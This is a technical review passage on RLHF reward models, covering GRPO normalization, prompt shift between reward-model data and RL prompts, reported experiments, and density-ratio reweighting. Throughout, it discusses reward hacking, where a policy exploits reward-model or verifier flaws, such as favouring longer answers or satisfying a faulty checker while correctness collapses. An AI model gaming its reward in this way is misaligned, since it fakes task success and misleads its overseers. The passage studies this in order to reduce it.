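*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the problem by writing each score as true quality plus noise, $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise has variance $\tau^2$. In a large group, the normalized advantages always have a mean square of 1, and the share that comes from true quality is

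$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2}.$$

If the noise in a prompt's reward scores has nine times the variance of the responses' true quality, 90% of the mean square of the normalized advantages comes from noise. The unnormalized advantages contain the same proportion of noise, but they are small when the scores are close together, so the prompt has little weight in the batch.

A trained reward model's errors are also more regular than noise, since it gives the same answer the same score every time. Suppose its scores on an unfamiliar prompt differ only because each extra word adds 0.00001 points. An answer's normalized advantage is then the number of standard deviations its length is above or below the group's average, as it would be if each word added 0.1 points. Because these updates all favour longer answers, they do not cancel over repeated sampling.

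The KL penalty offers less protection than it appears to when GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of a group's scores. Suppose a prompt has two equally probable answers, the reward model separates them by 0.01, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The closed form for the best policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by $\exp(0.01/0.1) \approx 1.11$, so the policy would write it 52.5% of the time. Under GRPO with groups of two, a group that contains both answers gives them advantages of +1 and −1. The average update is then the same as an unnormalized score difference of 1 would give, and the penalty balances it only when the odds have been multiplied by $\exp(1/0.1)$, or about 22,000. The policy would then write the higher-scoring answer almost every time. Real training may stop long before this point, and implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation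 before dividing, which limits the effect when the standard deviation is close to or below that constant.

Experiments mostly support leaving out the division by the standard deviation when a learned model supplies the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that leaving it out with a Bradley–Terry reward model improved the diversity of answers and their win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests of open-ended answers. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division made little difference. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls large updates based on nearly identical scores "illusory advantage" and attributes to them reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model instead of improving. *GARDO* (2025) found that removing the standard deviation reduced reward hacking in image models and improved their scores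 on measures not used as the reward.

Normalization can also change the final policy. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculated that, for a reward with a diversity bonus, normalization would shift the final mix of answers by up to 19 percentage points, and policies with 9 billion parameters ended within one point of the predictions. Normalization had only a small effect on results for a set of opinion questions in the same paper, where GRPO did about equally well with and without it for groups of two, and slightly worse with it for groups of four.

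None of these experiments compared covered prompts with uncovered ones, so the link to prompt shift rests on the assumption that scores are closer together on unfamiliar prompts. The translation tests described earlier suggest that they are only somewhat closer. Where the reward model is wrong and confident, leaving out the division does not help, and would even give those prompts more weight than others because their scores are further apart.

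*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers how far the reward model's weights would have to change before an answer's advantage changed sign. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation preserves its sign, but an answer whose advantage would flip after a tiny change in the weights can receive as large an update as one whose sign would withstand a much larger change.

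### How errors spread to covered prompts

One set of weights produces the policy's answers to every prompt, so an update for one prompt also changes the others. If the policy raises or lowers the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with learning rate $\eta$, then for a small step the change for another prompt $x'$ and answer $y'$ is

$$\Delta \log \pi(y'\mid x') \approx \eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x').$$

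The dot product is large when the same weights affect both answers in the same way, as they might for two answers with similar openings, formatting or length. Rewarding padded proofs can then also lengthen cooking advice. Useful habits can spread in the same way, so training on uncovered prompts is not always harmful.

A simple example shows how normalization and shared weights work together. Suppose a single parameter controls the length of all answers. On covered prompts, which make up 60% of the RL set, the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.5 with length, because people prefer concise answers there. On the uncovered 40%, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 and follow length exactly. Without normalization, the average push on the length parameter is

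$$0.6 \times (-0.5) + 0.4 \times 0.01 = -0.296,$$

so answers get shorter. With normalization it is

$$0.6 \times (-0.5) + 0.4 \times 1 = +0.1,$$

and answers get longer on every prompt, including those for which the reward model correctly prefers short ones. A large network can learn different habits for different requests, so the real effect should be weaker. How much weaker has to be measured.

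Rescaling advantages across a whole batch instead of within each prompt also lets uncovered prompts change the influence of covered ones. Ivison and colleagues standardized the advantages in each batch of 64 prompts together, which keeps small differences on one prompt small relative to those on other prompts. But if the advantages have a standard deviation of 1 on the covered half of a batch and 3 on the uncovered half, the combined standard deviation is about 2.2, so the covered prompts have less than half the influence they would have in a batch of their own.

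Errors can grow quickly if the policy already writes some of the answers that a faulty scorer accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) ran GRPO with a flawed automatic verifier for only 20 rounds, each with two prompts and eight answers per prompt. On test prompts, the share of answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions. The experiment did not use a reward model or vary prompt coverage, but it shows that 320 sampled answers can be enough for an error to spread from some of a policy's answers to nearly all of them.

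Task performance can also decline without prompt shift. Ivison and colleagues trained a policy for three passes over the UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model trained on the same collection. The policy's AlpacaEval 2 results kept improving, but its ability to follow checkable instructions peaked after half a pass, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked after one. An experiment on prompt shift therefore needs a comparison run with matched prompts, since over-optimization would cause some losses even without the shift.

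### Four reward models and three prompt sets

Ivison and colleagues made such a comparison in 2024, using models that are now several generations old. Their policy was Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on UltraFeedback alone and another on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets, including PRM800K, which consists of labelled mathematical solutions.

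They then ran PPO with each reward model on three sets of prompts: a random sample of UltraFeedback, math prompts from several collections, and the GSM8K training problems. Before PPO, the policy solved 46% of the GSM8K test problems. Training on the GSM8K prompts with either 70-billion-parameter reward model raised that score substantially, and the best run reached 62%. With the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, both sets of math prompts gave worse results than the UltraFeedback prompts. The math prompts from several collections also worked poorly with the smaller mixture model and the larger UltraFeedback model.

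Ivison and colleagues suggest that weaker reward models generalize poorly to prompts outside their training data. The result for the small UltraFeedback model fits this explanation, since only the RL prompts changed and the policy did best with the kind that had labels. Other results fit less well. The larger UltraFeedback model had trained on the same labelled prompts, so the density ratio was identical, yet the policy trained with it improved when GSM8K prompts were used. The small mixture model had labels for mathematical solutions and still performed poorly. The gathered prompts also came partly from UltraFeedback, so they were not entirely new to any of the reward models.

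Best-of-16 selection tests the reward models on GSM8K answers without training the policy on their scores. It raised accuracy from 46.0% to 60.5% with each of the smaller reward models, and to 67.0% and 67.5% with the larger ones. So the small UltraFeedback model could rank solutions to these problems reasonably well. Its poor results in PPO must have been partly due to what happened during optimization, such as response shift, where the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates.

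The gain to 62% also has more than one possible cause. When the larger mixture reward model scored answers to the full set of UltraFeedback prompts, the policy reached only 51.5% on GSM8K, although the same reward model reached 67.5% in best-of-16 selection. The reward model could evidently judge such problems, but the policy had trained on few of them. Using GSM8K prompts matched the training to the test, which could have raised the score even if the rewards were no more accurate.

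A second experiment compared the full set of UltraFeedback prompts with the equally large mixture described earlier, in which math and coding prompts replaced some of the UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives GSM8K accuracy, the average coding result and the average over all evaluations, first for the UltraFeedback prompts and then for the mixture.

| Reward model | GSM8K | Coding | All evaluations |
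|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 → 54.5 | 47.7 → 47.8 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
| 13B, mixture | 51.0 → 50.5 | 46.8 → 43.8 | 61.6 → 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 → 56.5 | 47.3 → 48.4 | 62.8 → 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5 → 52.0 | 46.1 → 44.9 | 61.8 → 61.1 |

The overall average fell slightly in every case. It fell by 0.7 points with each reward model trained on the mixture, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 points with the UltraFeedback models. If poor coverage were the cause, the drop should have been smaller with the models trained on the mixture, because they had more labels for mathematics and code, but differences this small may be noise. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already varied enough to train mathematics and coding, so changing the prompts mainly left fewer for other tasks.

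The loss was much larger when the policy was a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. With a 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, it averaged 65.8 after training on UltraFeedback prompts and 58.9 after training on mixed ones, below its starting average of 61.3. Its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The labelled and RL prompts were the same as in the Tülu 2 experiment, where the loss was only 0.4 points, so prompt coverage alone cannot predict the size of the loss. An unstable run may explain the difference, since Ivison and colleagues sometimes saw training collapse when they continued beyond one pass.

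### Mismatched reward models in RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report a larger set of PPO runs in *REWARDBENCH 2*, which introduces a benchmark of mostly unpublished prompts with four or more answers each. They trained reward models on two collections, separately and together. The Tülu 3 collection has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs selected from existing data sets. The table shows the best result for each collection when the reward model started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the fine-tuned model that later served as the policy.

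| Training data | Average | Factuality | Mathematics | Safety | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 63.5 | 74.3 | 62.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 |
| Skywork | 66.7 | 62.9 | 60.7 | 88.0 | 93.7 |
| Both | 68.2 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 |

On this evidence, a developer choosing between the two would prefer Skywork. Malik and colleagues then ran PPO with 17 reward models, each time starting from Tülu 3 8B SFT and using prompts from the Tülu collection. They averaged the results over nine tests and reported the best checkpoint for each reward model. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. The last two columns give the average after PPO and the average when the reward model instead chose the best of 16 answers. The best-of-16 average used a different selection of tests.

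| Reward model started from | Labelled data | Number | Benchmark score | After PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | Tülu, with or without Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tülu | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu, with or without Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Tülu | Tülu, deliberately corrupted | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

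The two reward models trained only on Skywork data improved the policy by 2.9 and 4.4 points, compared with about 6 points for the matched reward models. On average, their gain was roughly 40% smaller, even though they scored better on benchmarks than most of the matched models. The significant drop that Malik and colleagues describe is relative to the matched runs, not to the policy's starting point.

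The loss was smaller in the closest comparison, which covers four reward models that started from the same Tülu model and trained for one pass at the same learning rate. The one trained on Skywork data led to an average of 58.5, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 for the two trained on Tülu data and 60.4 for the one trained on both datasets. The loss was therefore 1.0 to 1.9 points, but the results for the two models trained on Tülu data differed by 0.8 even though their settings were identical.

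The result for the combined data agrees with the coverage theory. If the collections have no prompts in common, Tülu prompts make up about 77% of the combined set. The density ratio is then 1.3 on the RL prompts and $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is 1.14, whereas $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is infinite for Skywork alone. But the Tülu data also added labels from a different source and answers written by the policy's own starting model, and it more than quadrupled the number of pairs. Malik and colleagues found that shrinking either collection made reward models worse, so size alone could account for some of the difference.

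Results from the reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct are strong evidence that other kinds of mismatch can matter more than a mismatch in prompts. All three had trained on the Tülu prompts, and they had the best benchmark scores and best-of-16 results. In PPO, however, they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, less than the Skywork models did. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a successful reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

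The experiments do not establish why the base model matters so much. In a separate test, reward models slightly preferred answers from their own base model's family, but that preference should also have affected best-of-16 selection, where the Llama-based models did well. The value model may be involved, since developers often initialize it from the reward model.

It is still normal to take reward model training data and RL prompts from separate sources. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trained its reward models on the Skywork pairs and took its PPO prompts from Dolci-Instruct-RL, a collection used for the Olmo 3 models. It evaluated the policy on held-out Dolci prompts, which at least measures the result on the kind of prompts used in RL.

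### Changing only the RL prompts

A cleaner experiment would keep the reward model fixed and change only the prompts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals in RLHF*. They wrote a program called MuseD that generates logic problems from chains of syllogisms, with invented nouns so that common sense doesn't help. Because each problem's structure is known, the program can also check the steps of an answer. They trained a reward model on 15,000 pairs of answers to these problems and about 270,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

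In the main PPO run, the policy trained on the same 6,587 logic problems as the reward model, along with the UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues also generated more problems to bring the total to 20,000. A second run used a random 6,587 of these, and a third used all 20,000. The first row of the table is a baseline in which neither the reward model nor the policy trained on the logic problems.

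| Logic problems in PPO | Correct on new MuseD problems | Average on five other logic tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| The 6,587 with labels | 69.8% | 49.1% |
| 6,587 from the larger pool | 67.6% | 47.8% |
| All 20,000 | 75.9% | 42.3% |

Replacing the prompts lowered accuracy by about 2 points on MuseD and 1 point across the other tests. Li and colleagues suggest that the reward model scores answers more accurately on prompts it has trained on, but the evidence for this is weak. With 2,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference on MuseD could be due to chance. Among the other tests, accuracy fell by 9 points on one and rose by 3 to 4 points on two. The replacement pool also appears to have included the original problems, in which case about a third of the replacements were not new.

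More importantly, one program generated all the problems, so there was no prompt shift in the sense used here. The experiment compares reused prompts with fresh ones from the same source, and the small loss suggests that a reward model trained on 6,587 of these problems generalizes well to similar ones. The run with all 20,000 supports this, since it added more than 13,000 problems without preference labels and raised accuracy on MuseD by 6 points. Accuracy on the other logic tests fell by almost 7 points, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting. In this case the extra prompts hurt performance on other tasks even though the reward model covered those prompts well.

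More recent comparisons vary the prompts for other reasons. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) used the same 8-billion-parameter model to answer real user prompts from the LMSYS collection and synthetic prompts, then trained a policy on each set of answers. Training on the LMSYS prompts gave higher average rewards and win rates. But the test prompts also came from LMSYS, and the paper uses "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" to describe how the training prompts match the test prompts. The result shows the value of training on the kind of request that users will make, but provides little evidence about the reward model's coverage.

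*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) considers entirely random rewards, the extreme case of an uninformative scorer. It hypothesizes that their effect depends on the range of prompts. On a narrow set that the model already tends to answer correctly, random rewards could reinforce the correct answers and even improve test results. On a broad set, they could push the policy towards choosing words almost uniformly at random. The OLMo experiment compares 100 math prompts with 10,000 mixed ones. If the hypothesis is right, an improvement after training on uncovered prompts does not prove that the reward model scored the answers accurately.

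### Whether measured accuracy predicts policy quality

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark whose prompts differ from those in RL. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied how much this difference matters. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. They optimized a policy against each substitute and measured its gain in true reward as a share of the gain from optimizing the true reward directly.

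When Wen and colleagues used the same RewardBench prompts for testing reward models and for optimization, the rank correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could still produce policies of very different quality. They also computed accuracy and policy quality separately for each category of prompt. For policy quality in each category, the table compares its correlation with accuracy in the same category and its mean correlation with accuracy in the other four.

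| Policy quality on | Best-of-n: same category | Best-of-n: other categories | PPO: same category | PPO: other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Hard chat | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In best-of-n selection, the reward model's accuracy on math prompts predicted math results far better than its accuracy on any other category, but under PPO it was the worst of the five predictors. Wen and colleagues conclude that matching categories has no benefit under PPO, and suggest that different types of prompt influence one another during training. The averages in the table support a weaker conclusion, because matching still helped for hard chat, code and safety. Still, the math result would be expected if updates from other prompts had changed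 the policy's math answers. Best-of-n selection does not change the policy's weights, so errors on one prompt cannot affect the answers to another.

Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts or replace them with new prompts in the same category. As they changed more of the prompts, the correlation with policy quality under PPO steadily weakened. Best-of-n results were less sensitive to rewording.

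These findings imply that developers should test reward models on comparisons drawn from the RL prompts. The study does not measure the harm from training a reward model on the wrong prompts, because all ten reward models were trained on the same labelled prompts and differed only in label noise. PPO ran without a KL penalty, which may have made its results harder to predict than in ordinary training.

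### Selecting RL prompts by reward score

RL prompts often lack labels, so some developers use the reward model's own scores to choose among the prompts. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) first reports that newly collected prompts did not improve RLHF. The reward model scored the policy's answers from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant an answer was as good as a reference answer. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, and reward hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

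The proposed remedy, Pre-PPO, keeps the prompts with the lowest scores and adds them to the original set. It first normalizes scores within each subject, because typical scores differ between subjects. Comparing an answer with a reference for the same prompt also helps here because it can remove the constant $c(x)$.

A high score can mean that the policy already answers well or that the reward model overrates the answer, and training on the prompt gains little in either case. A low score is also ambiguous, because the reward model may underrate a good answer. For example, if two answers are both as good as their references, the reward model might score them 0.8 and 0.2 because it misjudges both prompts. Pre-PPO would discard the first prompt and keep the second, although the reward model is equally wrong about both. Selection by score can therefore reduce the overestimates that lead to reward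 hacking, but it does not identify which prompts the labelled data cover.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) also found that very high rewards can stop reflecting quality, but it changes the reward instead of the prompts. Its method, PAR, uses $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer. The sigmoid flattens as an answer's score rises above the reference, so a small score difference changes the reward about 14 times less when the answer is four points above the reference than when the two are equal. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation afterwards would undo most of this compression, because it scales small differences back up.

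Selecting prompts by the spread of their scores addresses the normalization problem more directly. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) shows that dividing by a small standard deviation can greatly overstate the advantage, and recommends removing prompts whose sampled outcomes vary little in reward. This would remove unfamiliar prompts whose answers the reward model scores about the same, along with familiar prompts whose answers really are about equally good, but it would keep prompts whose answers the reward model scores far apart in the wrong order.

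## Density ratios and reweighted reward training

A developer can leave the RL prompts unchanged and instead reweight the labelled comparisons when training the reward model. Importance weighting multiplies each comparison's loss by the density ratio of its prompt, so a labelled set with little mathematics can approximate one with the RL set's proportions. This requires no new labels, but the developer has to estimate the density ratio from the labelled and RL prompts.

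### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

The developer first runs every prompt through an embedding model, which converts a text into a fixed-length list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. A classifier, such as logistic regression, then learns to predict which set each prompt came from. Let $p(x)$ be its estimated probability that prompt $x$ came from the RL set, and let $n_{\text{label}}$ and $n_{\text{RL}}$ be the sizes of the two sets. If the probabilities are right, Bayes' rule gives

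$$\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = \frac{n_{\text{RL}}\,\rho(x)}{n_{\text{label}}\,\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) = \frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)} = \frac{n_{\text{label}}}{n_{\text{RL}}}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}.$$

This calculation does not use preference labels. The same classifier can also test whether the two sets differ.

In the earlier example, chat, code and mathematics make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the labelled prompts and 30%, 30% and 40% of the RL prompts. With 10,000 labelled prompts and 30,000 RL prompts, a classifier that recognizes only the category would give these results.

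| Category | Labelled prompts | RL prompts | $p$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 7,000 | 9,000 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Code | 2,500 | 9,000 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics | 500 | 12,000 | 0.96 | 8 |

The formula is very sensitive when $p$ is close to 1. If the classifier gave mathematical prompts a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.96, their weight would be 33. The probabilities therefore have to be well calibrated, and the classifier should score only prompts that it did not train on. A classifier that had memorized the labelled prompts would give them all a $p$ near zero, so their weights would also be near zero.

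Two properties of the true ratio help catch such errors. If the labelled set covers every kind of RL prompt, the weights average 1 over the labelled prompts, and the weighted labelled prompts match the RL prompts on any other average, such as length or the share that contain code. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, impose these properties as hard constraints while training a neural network to estimate the ratio. On tabular data, its weights gave lower error on the target distribution than unweighted training or older ratio estimators. One of their statistical guarantees failed in a test. How well it held on each split of the data depended on how far the labels had shifted, which reweighting the inputs cannot correct.

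### Fitting the ratio without a classifier

Other methods fit the weights directly. In the formulas below, $x_i$ is a labelled prompt and $x'_j$ an RL prompt. Kernel mean matching picks a weight $w_i$ for each labelled prompt so that the weighted average of a large set of features $f$ matches the RL average:

$$\min_{w}\; \Big\| \frac{1}{n_{\text{label}}}\sum_i w_i f(x_i) - \frac{1}{n_{\text{RL}}}\sum_j f(x'_j) \Big\|^2,$$

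usually with limits on the size of the weights. The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) fits a non-negative function $w$ by making it large on the RL prompts while holding its average on the labelled prompts at 1:

$$\max_{w}\; \frac{1}{n_{\text{RL}}}\sum_j \log w(x'_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n_{\text{label}}}\sum_i w(x_i) = 1.$$

Least-squares fitting minimizes the squared distance between $w$ and the true ratio over the labelled prompts. The true ratio is unknown, but expanding the square leaves only terms that the two samples can estimate:

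$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{2n_{\text{label}}}\sum_i w(x_i)^2 - \frac{1}{n_{\text{RL}}}\sum_j w(x'_j).$$

If the only features are the three categories, all these methods give the same weights as the classifier. They differ when prompts are varied and data are limited. In its basic form, kernel mean matching gives weights only for the labelled prompts used in the fit, whereas the other methods produce a function that also applies to prompts labelled later. The logarithm in KLIEP's objective heavily penalizes a ratio near zero on any RL prompt. Least-squares fitting has a closed-form solution when $w$ is a linear combination of fixed features, so it is quick to tune, but the solution can be negative and may need clipping at zero.

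### Effective sample size

Weighting makes the labelled set more representative at the cost of making it less informative. In the example, 500 mathematical comparisons carry 40% of the total weight, so chance features of those 500 strongly affect the reward model. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the example's 10,000 labels, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to about 36,900, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 2,710. A weighted average over the full set is about as precise as an ordinary average over 2,710 examples from the RL mix, provided that the quantity being averaged varies about equally within each category. For large samples, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $n/C_{\text{prompt}}^2$, so the coefficient that enlarges the error bound of Tang and colleagues also determines how much weighting reduces the effective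 sample size.

Enabe and Provasi split the error of a weighted loss into the same two parts. One comes from misestimating the ratio and does not shrink as labels are added. The other comes from random variation in the weighted sample and grows when a few weights are very large, so even accurately estimated ratios can make poor weights.

### Weights from high-dimensional embeddings

Three categories are easy to handle, but an embedding may have more than a thousand dimensions, and small differences in each can add up. Suppose the embeddings of both sets follow normal distributions with independent dimensions and differ only in their means, by a tenth of a standard deviation in every dimension. With $d$ dimensions, the average squared weight is $\exp(0.01d)$. The table shows the consequences, along with the accuracy of the best possible classifier on equal numbers of prompts from each set.

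| Dimensions | Classifier accuracy | Average squared weight | Effective size of 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 1.1 | 9,050 |
| 100 | 69% | 2.7 | 3,680 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 22,000 | below 1 |

The problem will often be milder with real embeddings, because their dimensions are correlated and a shift may affect only some of them. But a classifier that separates the two sets almost perfectly is a warning sign. The effective sample size computed from actual weights may look better than the one in the last row, because a sample of 10,000 would probably miss the rare prompts with the largest weights.

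Many differences a classifier detects have nothing to do with people's preferences. If one team stored its prompts with a line break at the end and another did not, a classifier given the raw text could tell the two sets apart every time, and the estimated ratios would be useless. A coarser embedding avoids this, but it may miss differences that matter, such as the one between school algebra and proofs. The embedding has to keep only what affects the judgement, and the classifier's accuracy does not show whether it does.

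Weighting cannot compensate for a category that has no labels. If the labelled set had no mathematics, the true ratio would average 0.6 over the labelled prompts, because chat and code make up 60% of the RL set. Ratios estimated with a flexible, calibrated classifier would also average about 0.6, and an average below 1 would reveal the gap. KLIEP would hide the gap because it forces the average to 1 by raising the weights on chat and code.

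### Keeping the weights under control

Several methods accept some bias in return for smaller weights. Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. Flattening, which Shimodaira proposed, raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. The relative ratio compares the RL prompts with a mixture of both sets instead of with the labelled prompts alone. If a share $\alpha$ of the mixture comes from the RL set, the relative ratio is

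$$w_\alpha(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\alpha\,w(x) + (1-\alpha)},$$

which cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. The table applies each method to the 10,000 labels in the example.

| Method | Chat | Code | Mathematics | Mathematics' share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 10,000 |
| Full ratio | 0.43 | 1.2 | 8 | 40% | 2,710 |
| Clipped at 3 | 0.43 | 1.2 | 3 | 20% | 5,990 |
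| Square root | 0.65 | 1.10 | 2.83 | 16% | 7,630 |
| Relative, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.45 | 1.18 | 4.71 | 28% | 4,500 |

Clipping the weights at 3 more than doubles the effective sample size, but mathematics then counts for half as much as it should. The best compromise depends on how wrong the unweighted reward model is and how many labels there are. In *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) argue that standard weights are suboptimal because they ignore the extra variance of a model trained on a finite sample. They optimize the weights and the model together, which significantly improved generalization when they retrained only the last layer of a neural network.

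Telescoping addresses a different problem. A classifier can't estimate a ratio accurately when the two distributions barely overlap, so telescoping inserts a series of intermediate distributions, estimates the easier ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiplies the results. The final weights are still large if the true ratio is large, so telescoping doesn't increase the effective sample size.

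A ratio without any upper limit is not always a serious problem. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give an example in which the labelled inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the target density is $-\log x$. The ratio goes to infinity as $x$ approaches 0, but its average square is only 2, so weighting halves the effective sample size. Most earlier theory assumed either a bounded ratio or one that was known exactly. Liu and colleagues' method estimates the relative ratio, which is bounded, then caps it slightly below its maximum and converts it back:

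$$w(x) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,w_\alpha(x)}{1-\alpha\,w_\alpha(x)}.$$

The cap matters because the conversion magnifies errors near the relative ratio's maximum. With $\alpha = 0.5$, mathematics has a relative ratio of 1.78, which converts to 8, while an estimate of 1.85 would convert to 12.3. They prove that regression with these weights learns at a near-optimal rate if the number of unlabelled samples grows fast enough relative to the number of labelled ones. This condition suits RLHF, where unlabelled prompts are cheap to collect. However, the proofs cover only kernel methods with a squared loss. They also require the ratio, raised to some power greater than two, to have a finite average, so they don't apply when a category has no labels.

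### Weighted training and weighted validation

With estimated weights $\hat w$, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

$$L_w(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat w(x_i)\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

The weight depends only on the prompt, so all comparisons from one prompt share it. If annotators ranked nine answers to some prompts and four to others, the 36 comparisons from a prompt in the first group outweigh the six from a prompt in the second, even before reweighting. The developer should then either average the loss within each prompt or, when estimating the ratio, count each labelled prompt once per comparison.

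Training can draw some examples more often instead of giving their updates more weight, as Gelada and Bellemare (2019) note in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift*, which studies learning from stored experience in Atari games. To match the RL mix over 10,000 draws, training would use each of the 500 mathematical comparisons eight times, which makes memorization more likely. Keeping all 500 mathematical comparisons and a random 375 each from chat and code gives the right proportions without repetition, but leaves only 1,250 of the 10,000 labels.

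The same weights can correct a held-out test:

$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i \hat w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{pair } i \text{ ranked correctly}]}{\sum_i \hat w(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a reward model ranks 76% of chat pairs, 72% of code pairs and 60% of mathematical pairs correctly. On 1,000 held-out labelled pairs, its ordinary accuracy is 74.2% and its weighted accuracy, which estimates its accuracy on the RL prompts, is 68.4%. Weighting raises the standard error from 1.4 to 2.9 points, mostly because only 50 of the pairs are mathematical. Weighted accuracy is a better guide than ordinary accuracy for choosing between reward models or deciding when to stop training. Computing it changes no parameters, so it also avoids the main doubt about weighted training of large networks.

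### Importance weighting in overparameterized networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018) raised that doubt in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class more heavily than the other, by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the predictions, even when Byrd and Lipton had flipped 5% of the labels. Penalizing large parameters (L2 regularization) restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports results consistent with these from smaller experiments.

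The shape of the loss explains why the effect fades. For a large score gap $\Delta$, the logistic loss is about $e^{-\Delta}$, and multiplying it by a weight gives

$$w\,e^{-\Delta} = e^{-(\Delta - \log w)}.$$

A weight of 8 is therefore equivalent to taking 2.1 points off the score gap, which is a large change when typical gaps are one or two points. But a network that can fit every training example keeps lowering the loss by widening all the gaps, and once they reach 50 points, a difference of two hardly moves the boundary between the classes. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain theoretically why the weights lose their effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

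Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the exponential tail of the loss and replace it with one that falls off more slowly, such as $1/\Delta$. The weight then multiplies the gap instead of adding to it. The gap grows with the cube root of the weight, so in a linear classifier with two perpendicular examples of equal length, a weight of 8 on one makes its gap twice as large as the other's, however long training continues. This fits their finding that cubing the usual weights works best in one theoretical setting. In image experiments with networks that fit the training data perfectly, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points. Early stopping improved results with both losses.

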